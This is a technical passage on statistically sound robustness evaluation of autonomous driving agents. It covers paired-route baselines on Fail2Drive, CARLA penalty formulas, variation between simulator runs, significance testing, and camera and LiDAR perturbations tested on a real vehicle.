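Typing errors lower LMDrive's driving score by 20% on the short routes but appear to raise it by 26% on the full set. Misleading instructions lower the score by 34 points on the short routes and by only 4 on the full set. LMDrive normally covers just 44% of its route on the full set, so it has often failed before a wrong instruction can do much harm. A tester who had only the full set might conclude that LMDrive is fairly resistant to misleading instructions.

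Low baselines don't inflate an absolute drop as they do a relative drop, but an absolute drop can still understate an agent's sensitivity. An agent with a baseline of 5 can't lose more than five points, however sensitive it is. The practical solution is to report the baseline next to every drop and compare drops only between agents with similar baselines.

A relative drop also reaches 100% only when the score falls to zero, but an agent that has lost all its ability often still scores above zero. The constant-speed car without sensors, for example, scored 48.57 on Bench2Drive's Dev10 routes. An agent that fell from 90 to 49 there would have lost nearly everything its sensors contributed, but its relative drop would be only 46%. Dividing the drop by the agent's original lead over the car without sensors gives 99% instead. This requires an extra run of that car on the same routes and works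 badly for agents that barely beat it.

### What pairing isolates

Some stretches of road are harder than others. On a paired route, this difficulty affects both scores, so it largely cancels out when the tester compares them. Without pairs, the tester might use a published score from another benchmark as the baseline and get very different results. The table compares the drivers' scores on the altered routes with two baselines.

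| Agent | Published Bench2Drive score | Drop from that score | Drop from the paired routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 59% | 0.8% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 34% | 3.4% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 23% | 9.4% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 21% | 16.5% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 16% | 13.2% |
| TF++ | 84.2 | 10% | 9.5% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 4% | 7.4% |

With the published baseline, TCP has the largest drop instead of the smallest. Nearly all of its loss occurs between Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive's familiar routes, before any unfamiliar object appears. Those routes are familiar only in their type of scenario. They are in different places and on other kinds of road, and slow driving may also be scored differently. The pairs are meant to remove these influences, so they correctly show that the new objects made little difference to TCP's driving score, but they don't show how poorly TCP copes with the new places.

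The meaning of a drop also depends on what happens on the familiar route. In the animal scenarios, a pedestrian crosses on the familiar route and an animal crosses on the altered one. The car has to brake in both cases, so the drop measures whether the agent recognises the animal as a reason to brake.

In three of the four behaviour classes, by contrast, the familiar route has no scenario, and the car only has to follow the road. On the altered route, it must follow pedestrians walking in the lane, or wait 60 seconds for an obstacle or a wall to disappear. SimLingo's harmonic mean falls from 98.5 to 19.7 on the pedestrian routes, where it collides in 87% of cases. All four strong agents fall from about 100 to zero on the wall routes, most of which have a picture of a road printed on the wall. These are serious failures, but the scores fall because the task is harder as well as unfamiliar.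 The average drops of 53.6% for behaviour and 7.2% for braking therefore measure different things.

A baseline without a scenario works better in the robustness category, because the correct response on the altered route is also to keep driving. However, the score doesn't always reflect an agent's reaction to the alteration. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on the altered routes, but their scores remained high.

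The pairs also can't show why an agent lost points. When stickers or snow covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of routes. The agent still detected the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises as a failure to stop.

A relative drop of 100% can also hide different baselines. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TF++ fell from 33 to zero. When they removed the cones, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero. TF++ was already failing most of these routes with the sign in place, whereas PlanT 2.0 had driven them perfectly before the cones were removed.

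A large drop is meaningful only if the altered routes are passable. As Bulat and colleagues point out, Fail2Drive checks this through the expert's performance. The expert succeeds on 95.3% of the altered routes, so almost all of them can be driven. But the expert reads the simulator's true state, so its success does not prove that camera images contain enough information to complete every route.

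### How the penalty formula changes the drop

The same additional infraction can cause different drops under the two versions of the CARLA penalty. The older formula multiplies the score by 0.60 for each vehicle collision, so one more collision always costs 40% of the score. Under Leaderboard 2.1, the penalty is 1/(1 + *S*), where *S* is the weighted sum of infractions. An additional infraction of weight *c* causes a relative drop of

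$$1 - \frac{1+S}{1+S+c} = \frac{c}{1+S+c}$$

which shrinks as *S* grows. The table shows what one more vehicle collision, with a weight of 0.70, costs an agent that completes the route.

| Vehicle collisions in the baseline run | Multiplied penalty: relative drop | Absolute drop | Version 2.1: relative drop | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40.0 points | 41% | 41.2 points |
| 1 | 40% | 24.0 points | 29% | 17.2 points |
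| 3 | 40% | 8.6 points | 18% | 5.9 points |

Suppose a camera fault adds one vehicle collision to each route for two agents, one that normally has no collisions and one that normally has three. Under the multiplied penalty, their relative drops are equal. Under version 2.1, the relative drop is less than half as large for the agent that normally has three, so that agent looks more robust even though the fault added the same number of collisions to both. The absolute drop makes the worse agent look more robust under either formula.

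The multiplied penalty is not always fairer, though. If a perturbation doubles the number of collisions, the relative drop under this formula depends heavily on how many there were before. An agent that goes from one collision to two loses 40% of its score, while one that goes from eight to sixteen, as could happen on a long route, loses 98%. Under version 2.1, the same agents lose 29% and 46%. The fairer formula therefore depends on whether the perturbation adds a fixed number of infractions or multiplies the existing ones.

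The choice of formula hardly matters on short routes, but a published drop on long routes means very little unless the paper states its formula.

### Later results on Fail2Drive

Other researchers have since tested more agents on Fail2Drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several of them and adds a system of the same name, which extends SimLingo with a small network that determines at each moment whether the model generates text before planning. AlignDrive and BevAD are camera-based agents, and SparseDriveV2 appeared earlier in the comfort comparison. All scores in the table are harmonic means.

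| Agent | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BevAD | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2% |
| AlignDrive | 75.2 | 65.5 | 12.9% |
| BridgeDrive | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.0% |
| TFv6 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% |
| AutoMoT | 76.2 | 61.6 | 19.2% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 71.9 | 57.4 | 20.2% |
| BLUE | 84.8 | 65.6 | 22.7% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 83.1 | 80.1 | 3.6% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 93.5 | 85.5 | 8.6% |
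| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 95.1 | 91.4 | 3.9% |
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | 90.0 | 86.4 | 4.0% |

Ling and colleagues trained BLUE on other routes and used Fail2Drive only for evaluation. BLUE has a higher driving score than SimLingo on both the familiar routes (85.7 against 82.6) and the altered ones (73.9 against 71.7). But its relative drop in driving score is larger, at 13.8% against 13.2%, because its percentage gain over SimLingo is greater on the familiar routes. A ranking by this drop would therefore put SimLingo first despite its lower scores. BLUE's relative drop in success rate is slightly smaller than SimLingo's.

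*RoG-DAgger* (2026), a method for further training an already trained agent, also improves on SimLingo in three of the four categories. Its harmonic mean is 30.8 points higher on the altered behaviour routes. SimLingo does better in the robustness category, so the additional training may have made the agent more prone to react when it should keep driving.

The four systems at the bottom of the table have much smaller drops, but their developers had worked with Fail2Drive. AutoAgent0, the supervisory system in *AUTOAGENTO*, leaves the driving agent unchanged. It checks each planned path against a set of rules and, if none passes, uses a vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre. For the Fail2Drive runs, its developers trained additional detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles on frames from CARLA. They also compared six acceptance thresholds for the system on 34 of the benchmark's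 routes, and the one they use did best. They did not measure how much of the improvement comes from the detectors.

Huang and colleagues revised ROSE-Drive's programmed skills using 68 of Fail2Drive's 200 routes, although the benchmark's rules describe it as strictly a held-out test set. ROSE-Drive's final scores are therefore not comparable with those of agents that had never encountered the benchmark's scenarios.

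Huang and colleagues also tested the version from before these revisions, which gives a better idea of how well the skills transfer. Averaged over familiar and altered routes, it raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64% to 82%, and the final version raised it to 89%. Most of that gain therefore came before the work on Fail2Drive, but only about half of the gain in driving score did. The driving score was 74.8 for AutoMoT alone, 81.3 with the earlier version and 87.4 with the final one. These averages don't show how much the earlier version's scores dropped on the altered routes.

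The final version raised AutoMoT's driving score by 13.4 points on the development routes and by 12.3 points on the 132 routes the developers had not used, so the revisions were evidently not tailored to individual routes. But because both sets belong to the same benchmark, this result is weaker evidence about scenario types the developers had never seen.

UniAD with the AutoAgent0 supervisory system is the clearest case of a small drop at a moderate score. It scores 68.7 on the familiar routes and 69.1 on the altered ones, so it has no drop. BridgeDrive without AutoAgent0 loses 16% but still scores nine points higher on the altered routes than UniAD with AutoAgent0.

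## Random variation between runs

UniAD with AutoAgent0 gained 0.4 points on Fail2Drive's altered routes, but this gain is probably due to chance, because CARLA scores often vary by more than that between runs with the same setup. Every measured drop in score also includes some of this variation, which can make an agent look more or less robust than it is.

### Sources of variation

A network starts training with random weights and processes its examples in random order, so two agents trained with the same code and data drive differently. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (Klingner, Müller and colleagues, 2022) reports two training runs of TransFuser, the predecessor of TF++, on the same data with different seeds. At the end of training, one version scored 26.3 on ten long routes and the other 17.5, though part of that gap may come from the simulator.

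The effect is easier to isolate in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator that repeats runs exactly. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports two repetitions of one experiment there, each with several separately trained agents. The rate of catastrophic failures differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the repetitions at every difficulty level. At the hardest level, individual agents' rates ranged from 0% to 48%. *CLOVER* (2026) notes that training is the main source of variation in NAVSIM, because scoring there is also deterministic once an agent is trained.

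Traffic also causes variation between runs. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with the same traffic seed. CARLA also leaves out a pedestrian whose starting position is occupied. Two runs with the same seed can therefore have different numbers of pedestrians, and CARLA doesn't record how many appeared.

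The simulator's own physics and timing add variation. When Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, the runs diverged at a collision and ended with driving scores of either 53.7 or 32.2.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured how common such differences are. They cut CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes into 128 segments and had TF++ drive each one ten times. TF++ makes no random choices while driving, so they attributed all differences to the simulator. The infractions varied between runs in 40 segments, or 31%. At one four-way stop, small differences in the cars' positions led to four outcomes: TF++ got through safely, got stuck facing another car, hit that car, or got stuck and then hit several vehicles. In another segment, a bug let TF++ drive through a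 street barrier every time, but the simulator counted from zero to five collisions.

Osikowicz and colleagues suspect several causes of this variation. Tasks that run in parallel can finish in a different order, which can also change rounding errors. Some code may follow the computer's clock instead of simulated time, so a slower machine produces a different run. Their tests used an old version of CARLA, 0.9.10.1. Newer versions are supposed to be more repeatable, but Bulat and colleagues still found variation between runs in 2026. Osikowicz and colleagues also tried 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, and none varied.

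Finally, some agents make random choices while driving. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes EnDfuser, an agent built on TF++'s perception. EnDfuser generates 128 candidate paths and follows one picked at random. To measure this variation alone, a tester needs a deterministic simulator. Bulat and colleagues used one to test a warehouse robot, so their repeated runs differed only because of the robot's own choices.

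Changing several sources of randomness at once can be misleading. *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for identifying driving styles, at first used a single seed for both training and the choice of test drives. One model's measured gain fell from 1.16 to 0.07 once the test drives were kept the same, so nearly all of the original gain had come from the choice of drives.

In most robustness tests, the same trained model drives both the baseline and the perturbed runs, so the training seed adds no noise to the measured drop in score. However, the result applies only to that model. The same agent trained with a different seed might be more or less sensitive to the perturbation.

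### How large the variation is

According to the FAQ for LEAD, the project that produced TFv6, scores for the same trained model typically differ between evaluations by about 1–2 points on Bench2Drive, 5–7 on Longest6 v2 and 1 on the Town13 routes. These figures are rules of thumb and may be either standard deviations or ranges.

Much of the difference in variation between Bench2Drive and Longest6 probably comes from the number of routes. If routes vary independently, the variation in their mean shrinks with the square root of their number. Longest6 has 36 routes and Bench2Drive has 220, so the variation on Longest6 should be about 2.5 times as large (√(220/36)), which would be 2.5–5 points. Longer routes may explain the rest, since they give runs more opportunities to diverge. On Town13, one point of variation is more than a fifth of the 4.44 that Koran and colleagues measured for TF++.

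Scores vary between runs even for drivers without learned parts. The rule-based expert that Klingner and colleagues used scored 46.8 on their ten long routes, with a standard deviation of 7.2 over three runs. Because the expert is not trained, this variation must come from the traffic and the simulator.

Wintel and colleagues trained EnDfuser with three seeds and evaluated each model nine times. The standard deviation over the 27 evaluations was 4 to 6 points, which includes variation from both training and evaluation. They also tested a safety rule that stops the car when the candidate paths differ too much in speed. On the LAV benchmark, a set of CARLA routes in towns withheld from training, the average driving score was 76.4 without the rule and 78.1 with it. The difference has a standard error of 1.2 points even if all 27 evaluations are treated as independent, so the gain could be due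 to chance.

### How the variation enters a drop

A drop is the difference between two noisy scores, so it is noisier than either. If single evaluations have a standard deviation of *σ* and the tester runs each condition *n* times, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and three runs per condition, the difference between two conditions' mean scores has a standard error of 1.22 points. The 95% interval is ±3.4 points, or 2.78 standard errors. The usual factor of 1.96 would be too small because the tester has to estimate the standard deviation from only six runs.

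A relative drop also depends on the baseline, so the last two columns divide the interval by baselines of 88 and 25.

| Runs per condition | Standard error | 95% interval | Relative to 88 | Relative to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.22 points | ±3.4 points | ±3.9% | ±13.6% |
| 5 | 0.95 points | ±2.2 points | ±2.5% | ±8.8% |
| 10 | 0.67 points | ±1.4 points | ±1.6% | ±5.6% |

The same error is about 3.5 times as large relative to the lower baseline as it is relative to the higher one. The two baselines are close to those of PlanT 2.0 and TCP on Fail2Drive, so with this much noise, TCP's measured relative drop of 0.8% would be compatible with a true loss of 14%.

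Dividing by the baseline is accurate only for small drops, because the baseline is itself uncertain. With *B* and *P* for the mean baseline and perturbed scores, a better approximation is

$$SE_{\text{relative}} \approx \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{SE_P^2 + \left(\frac{P}{B}\right)^2 SE_B^2}$$

Scores may also vary by different amounts in the baseline and perturbed conditions. The score of an agent that finishes nearly every route without an infraction has little room to vary, but a perturbation that causes occasional crashes can make it much less stable. With three runs per condition, if the standard deviation is 1.5 points in the baseline and 3 under the perturbation, the standard error of the difference is 1.94 points, compared with 1.22 if both standard deviations were 1.5. Testers should therefore repeat the perturbed runs too, rather than assume they are as stable as the baseline.

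### Success rates and the number of routes

For a success rate *p* on *N* routes, the binomial formula gives the standard error directly:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If an agent succeeds on 60% of 100 routes, the standard error of its success rate is 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points. This error covers both the choice of routes and the variation between runs. It measures how far the result might be from the agent's success rate on all routes of this kind.

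Rerunning the same 100 routes usually changes the result by less. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 50 routes, always fails on 30 and has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of the other 20. Its expected success rate is 60%, but only the results on the 20 uncertain routes can change between runs, so the standard deviation between reruns is 2.2 percentage points.

Running each route three times reduces the variation between reruns from 2.2 to 1.3 points, but it reduces the total error for new routes only from 4.9 to 4.5. Driving 300 different routes once each takes the same number of runs and would reduce the total error to 2.8. Adding routes is therefore better than repeating them, unless the goal is to find out how an agent drives on a particular set of routes.

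### What paired routes and shared seeds gain

Pairing also removes much of the error from the choice of routes, because a paired route's difficulty affects both conditions. If a perturbation makes the agent in the example fail 12 of the 50 routes on which it always succeeded, its expected success rate falls from 60% to 48%.

If the tester treats the two results as unrelated samples, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so a drop of 12 points is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). Comparing the runs route by route gives a clearer result. On the 20 uncertain routes, the agent will typically go from success to failure on 5 and from failure to success on 5 others. Adding the 12 routes lost to the perturbation gives 17 losses and 5 gains.

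McNemar's test uses only the routes where the outcome changed. If the perturbation had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With *b* losses and *c* gains, and *b* the larger, the exact two-sided probability of a result at least this uneven is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For 17 losses and 5 gains this is 0.017, so the same drop is now statistically significant.

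Shared seeds could sharpen the comparison further. If the same seed always produced the same outcome on the 20 uncertain routes, the ten chance changes would disappear, leaving 12 losses and no gains (p = 0.0005).

Much of this advantage can disappear in practice. In CARLA, runs with the same seed can diverge after a collision, and pedestrians may move differently from the start of the run. The perturbation also changes the traffic that the car meets, even in a simulator that repeats perfectly. For example, if camera noise makes the car reach a junction two seconds late, it meets a different gap. Shared seeds therefore help most when the agent rarely crashes and the perturbation barely changes its driving before the critical moment. Pairing runs by route still helps after they diverge.

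### Pairing by training seed

Comparisons between trained agents can also be paired by seed. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave BridgeDrive a module that learns how much weight to give different parts of the scene. They trained this version and an equal-weight control three times each, then tested both on Bench2Drive's 220 routes under matched simulator conditions.

| Training seed | MOVER | Control | Difference |
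|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.61 | 96.25 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 95.83 | 95.48 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 97.12 | 96.02 | 1.10 |

MOVER did better with all three seeds, by 0.60 points on average. But the 95% interval from a paired t-test runs from −0.47 to 1.67, so the data are also compatible with no improvement. A sign test, which counts only how often each version wins, can't reach significance with three pairs, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. Getting below 0.05 would take six wins out of six.

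Pairing narrowed the confidence interval only from ±1.22 to ±1.07 points. The two versions' scores had a correlation of about 0.77, so pairing reduced the standard error from 0.44 to 0.25 points. However, the paired test uses only three differences, so its interval extends 4.30 standard errors to each side instead of 2.78.

With three runs per condition, pairing by seed narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.58. If the runs diverge so early that their scores are uncorrelated, pairing makes the interval about 55% wider, which would take it from ±3.4 to ±5.3 points in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Testers should decide on the analysis before they see the results, since choosing whichever interval is narrower would overstate the evidence.

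### Choosing the analysis

McNemar's test is suitable for comparing success rates when each route is run once in each condition. It is not suitable when the tester runs each of 100 routes three times and counts the results as 300 separate pairs, because repeated runs of one route tend to have the same outcome and so provide less information than runs on 300 different routes. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, avoids this mistake by treating each instruction pair, with all its repeats and rewordings, as one unit.

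For driving scores, or for several runs per route, a bootstrap over routes works better. In a test with 100 pairs of routes, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all runs of each pair together.
2. Calculate the drop from this new sample.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

This method works for both the relative and the absolute drop, because the tester recalculates both mean scores for each sample. It also doesn't require normally distributed scores. Route scores are rarely normally distributed, since many are exactly 100 and others cluster around the values for one or two infractions.

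Bulat and colleagues instead resample the runs within each scenario variant, which suits their question of where an agent's behaviour changes along a fixed series of variants. The resulting interval covers only the variation between runs, so it would usually be too narrow for a general claim about unfamiliar obstacles.

When the runs are not paired, Osikowicz and colleagues suggest tests such as the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the scores. Three runs per condition are too few for this test. Even if all three perturbed scores are lower than all three baseline scores, the two-sided p-value is 0.10, however large the drop. With four runs per condition, it can be as low as 0.03.

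### What three seeds can detect

CARLA researchers usually repeat an evaluation at least three times and average the results. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a guide in the GitHub repository autonomousvision/carla_garage, recommends this as a minimum and criticises the return of single-seed evaluations at recent conferences. Work on LAV required training three models and evaluating each three times, because chance otherwise heavily influenced the results.

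"Three seeds" can therefore mean three evaluations of one model or three separately trained models. If *a* trained models are each evaluated *m* times, the standard error of the mean score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{a\,m}}$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between models trained with the same method and 1.5 points between runs of the same model. Evaluating one model nine times then estimates the method's mean score with a standard error of 2.1 points. Evaluating three models three times each reduces the error to 1.3 points, and evaluating nine models once each reduces it to 0.8. Repeated evaluations of one model do not reduce the variation from training, but training takes a lot of compute, so evaluating three models three times each is a reasonable compromise.

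If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs per condition are enough for a t-test to detect a drop of about 4.6 points four times out of five. With ten runs, it can detect a drop of about 2 points equally often. Ranking agents by robustness is harder, because it compares two drops and therefore four noisy scores. With three runs per score, the 95% interval for the difference between the two drops is ±4 points, so a tester couldn't reliably say that an agent that lost 10 points was more robust than one that lost 13.

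Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If their standard deviation is 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.3 to 3.1 points. A small figure after the ± sign is therefore weak evidence that an agent drives consistently.

More repeats take a lot of computing time. The CARLA scenarios that Foster and colleagues collected averaged about 13 minutes each, and the longest took more than two hours. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a smaller check before the main experiment, running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Robustness testers can use these unperturbed runs to calculate the "drop" between two baseline sets. If the drop under a perturbation is no larger than this, the perturbation has had no measurable effect.

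## Sensor corruptions and deployment faults

Sensor corruptions alter the camera images or LiDAR scans that a driving agent receives, for example by adding noise or fog. Deployment faults delay or drop these images and scans without altering their content, introduce errors into the measured position or speed, or delay the agent's commands. Testers can add either kind of fault to an existing route without changing the road or the traffic.

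### How testers generate corruptions

Most image corruptions are short calculations on pixel values. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel. With a standard deviation of 20, a pixel of brightness 120 might become 103 or 141. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, synthetic fog lowers contrast and saturation, and cutout covers parts of the image with black rectangles. A single number in the calculation, such as the standard deviation of the noise, usually sets the severity.

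LiDAR corruptions remove, move or add points. To imitate fog, rain and snow on a real car, Lambertenghi and colleagues delete distant points more often than near ones. A point *d* metres away survives with probability

$$P(d) = e^{-\alpha d}$$

where *α* sets the severity. If *α* is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 metres survive and 37% of those at 50 metres. If it is 0.06, the shares are 55% and 5%. The software also adds false points close to the car, because fog and snow reflect some of the laser light straight back.

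Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) set severities by eye in an earlier comparison of 32 image perturbations, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last understandable setting as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. They left out changes such as large rotations, after which even a human couldn't tell how to steer. Because the steps depend on human eyesight, noise and fog at level 3 may not be equally hard for a network.

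In a closed-loop test, the software has to corrupt every frame before the agent receives it, and errors can build up faster when the corruption stays the same from frame to frame. Suppose noise turns the car one degree left or right, at random, at each of ten successive plans. The errors partly cancel and typically add up to about three degrees (√10). Dirt on a lens stays in the same place, so its errors may all turn the car the same way and add up to ten degrees.

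On the real car, a camera image arrived every 33 milliseconds and a LiDAR scan every 200. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded 5 camera and 11 LiDAR perturbations that took longer than these intervals to apply, including a snow model that needed 36 seconds per scan. Their image fog took 288 milliseconds. A car at 20 km/h travels 1.6 metres in that time, so a road test would have measured the effects of fog and delay together.

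### Image errors and driving in two simulators

In their 2025 comparison, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested SegFormer, which labels every pixel of a street image as road, vehicle and so on, and DAVE-2, a small network that steers and sets the throttle from a camera image. They scored SegFormer by the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five corruption severities in each of two simple simulators, so every success rate below covers 50 drives.

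| Perturbation | Label overlap (SegFormer) | Success in Udacity (DAVE-2) | Success in Donkey Car (DAVE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise, which scatters very bright and very dark pixels over the image, greatly reduced SegFormer's accuracy but hardly affected the driving. Snow barely affected SegFormer's labels, but DAVE-2 failed 70% of its snow drives in the Udacity simulator. These results are only indirect evidence about whether perception errors predict driving failures, because SegFormer labelled the pixels but did not drive the car.

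Snow was among the most harmful perturbations in Udacity but nearly harmless in Donkey Car, even though the networks, trained separately in each simulator, had the same design. Contrast changes did far more harm in Donkey Car than in Udacity. A ranking of perturbations from one simulator may therefore be of little use in another.

### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

The July 2026 real-vehicle study by Lambertenghi and colleagues compares systems' offline errors with how the same systems drive. They tested a steering-only camera system modelled on DAVE-2 with 41 perturbations at five severities, and Autoware Mini, a LiDAR system, with 31 perturbations at three severities. Autoware Mini groups laser points into objects and uses a map to plan a path around them.

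They tested at three levels:

- At the model level, they perturbed a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 LiDAR scans and compared each system's output with its output on the clean data.
- In the hardware-in-the-loop tests, they replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to measure processing time.
- In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, they perturbed the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with no lane markings and with parked cars partly blocking the lane.

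The study comprises more than 740 test runs, over a million predictions and more than 48 hours of driving on public roads. In 119 of these runs, the testers tried perturbations on the moving car, starting at the strongest severity and moving to weaker ones only after a failure. At the strongest severity, the car failed under 15 of the 36 camera perturbations that were fast enough to test and under 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations. The two sets of perturbations aren't matched in severity, so these figures don't show that the LiDAR system is less robust.

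For the camera system, the offline error is the mean squared difference between the steering angles predicted from perturbed and clean images. The table shows how poorly this error matched the system's actual driving in some cases.

| Camera perturbation | Offline error, mean over severities | Offline error, worst severity | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 5.78 | Steering too erratic to start at levels 2–5 |
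| Raindrops | 0.80 | 1.88 | Finished at level 5 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | 1.30 | Finished at level 5, with very jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 0.73 | Oversteered at levels 3–5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 0.50 | Oversteered at levels 3–5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 0.39 | Oversteered at level 5, after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 0.10 | Collided at level 5, after 96% of the route |

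One reason for the mismatch is that squaring an error removes its direction. A mean squared error of 0.10 corresponds to about 18 degrees at the steering wheel. An error of that size may do little more than shake the car if it alternates between left and right, but it pushes the car steadily off course if it always goes left. Averaging also hides brief errors. Under a white-balance change, the mean squared error never exceeded 0.03, but at one moment the steering command was off by about a sixth of a turn. The car might recover from that on a straight road but might not in a curve between parked cars.

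The LiDAR results show a similar mismatch between detection losses and driving outcomes. Randomly removing points made the system miss up to 35% of the objects it detected in the clean recording, yet the car finished its route at the strongest severity. Uniform noise added only to the points on detected vehicles made it miss at most about 5%, but the car collided at all three severities. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish from the detections and reappear a few scans later, which could prevent the planner from settling on a path. At 20 km/h and five scans per second, the car moves 1.1 metres between scans, so it can get dangerously close to a parked car that is missing from only a few scans.

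Offline errors still partly predict failure on the road. Across all comparable settings, the rank correlation between offline error and failure was 0.56 for the camera system. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five camera settings with the largest offline errors was among the five that failed most often on the road. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 119 runs covered each setting only about once. Most failure rates were therefore either 0% or 100%, and dozens of settings probably tied for the top five. Chance may also explain single results, such as the collision near the end of the route under the high-pass filter.

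The names of the perturbations can also be misleading. The fast LiDAR fog led to a collision at every severity, but it left only 77% of detections intact on average, compared with 88% and 95% for the slow physical models it replaced. These collisions therefore don't show that the car would crash in real fog.

Synthetic raindrops seem to have been too mild. The camera system finished its route with synthetic raindrops at the highest severity, but it failed all three runs with real ones, after 35–61% of a somewhat longer route. Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the system on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. They drove the old and new versions three times each in five conditions: normal driving, a wet road, sun glare, mud on the windscreen and raindrops. The new version finished all 15 runs and the old one finished 4. So crude corruptions can be useful for training even if they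 are poor predictors of failures in real weather.

### Errors measured only up to the failure

In the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues also measured cross-track error, the car's average sideways distance from a reference area based on three normal drives. When a run failed, they excluded the last five metres before the failure and everything after it. This keeps the final swerve from dominating the average, but a run that fails early can still have a low average error.

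A car that crashes can score better on cross-track error than one that finishes its route. For example, one car might stay within 0.2 metres of the reference path for 30 metres and then hit a parked car, while another finishes a 300-metre route with several curves at an average error of 0.5 metres.

In the study, cross-track error was sometimes lower when a system failed than when it succeeded. The LiDAR system collided at every severity of Gaussian noise on the points of detected vehicles, with an error of 0.71. When points were randomly removed, it finished the route with an error of 0.80. Under glass blur, the camera system's error was 0.73 when it failed and 1.29 when it succeeded.

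Measures calculated only from successful runs have a related problem, because a perturbation can change which runs are counted. In the 2025 comparison, DAVE-2 averaged 97 seconds per road in Udacity without perturbations and only 32.5 seconds on its successful drives in snow. The snow may have made the car go faster, but 70% of the drives in snow failed and were left out of the average, and the remaining ones were probably on easier roads.

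Testers can avoid this by comparing runs only over the stretch that every run completed, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did for the two versions of the camera system in bad weather. Testers who report the error over each run's full length should report the completion rate next to it.

### Dropped and outdated images

When a camera frame is lost, the agent usually has to plan from the previous one. At 20 frames per second, each consecutive lost frame adds 50 milliseconds to the image's age. Severity depends more on how the lost frames are spread than on their share of the total. If each frame independently has a 50% chance of being lost, the image is on average 50 milliseconds out of date. If the camera freezes for one second out of every 20, only 5% of frames are lost and the average is about 26 milliseconds, but the agent sometimes drives on an image that is a full second old.

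*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the SWIFT agent depends on current images. The agent has a large video model that updates its view of the scene once per second and a small network that plans ten times per second. The small network combines current images with the video model's latest output, which is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old. Without current images, the agent's driving score on Bench2Drive fell from 80.3 to 69.5, and its success rate fell from 56.4% to 39.6%. In the emergency-braking scenarios, the success rate fell from 88% to 62%.

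On NAVSIM, which scores each plan without providing new images along the way, removing the current images lowered the score by only 1.7 to 3.1 points from about 91. The larger loss on Bench2Drive suggests that outdated images do more harm in a closed loop, although the benchmarks also contain different situations and the two versions of SWIFT use different image encoders.

### How far the car travels during a delay

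A car travelling at *v* metres per second moves *vL* metres before a command delayed by *L* seconds takes effect.

| Speed | 100 ms | 200 ms | 500 ms | 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.6 m | 1.1 m | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 2.8 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 2.8 m | 5.6 m | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |

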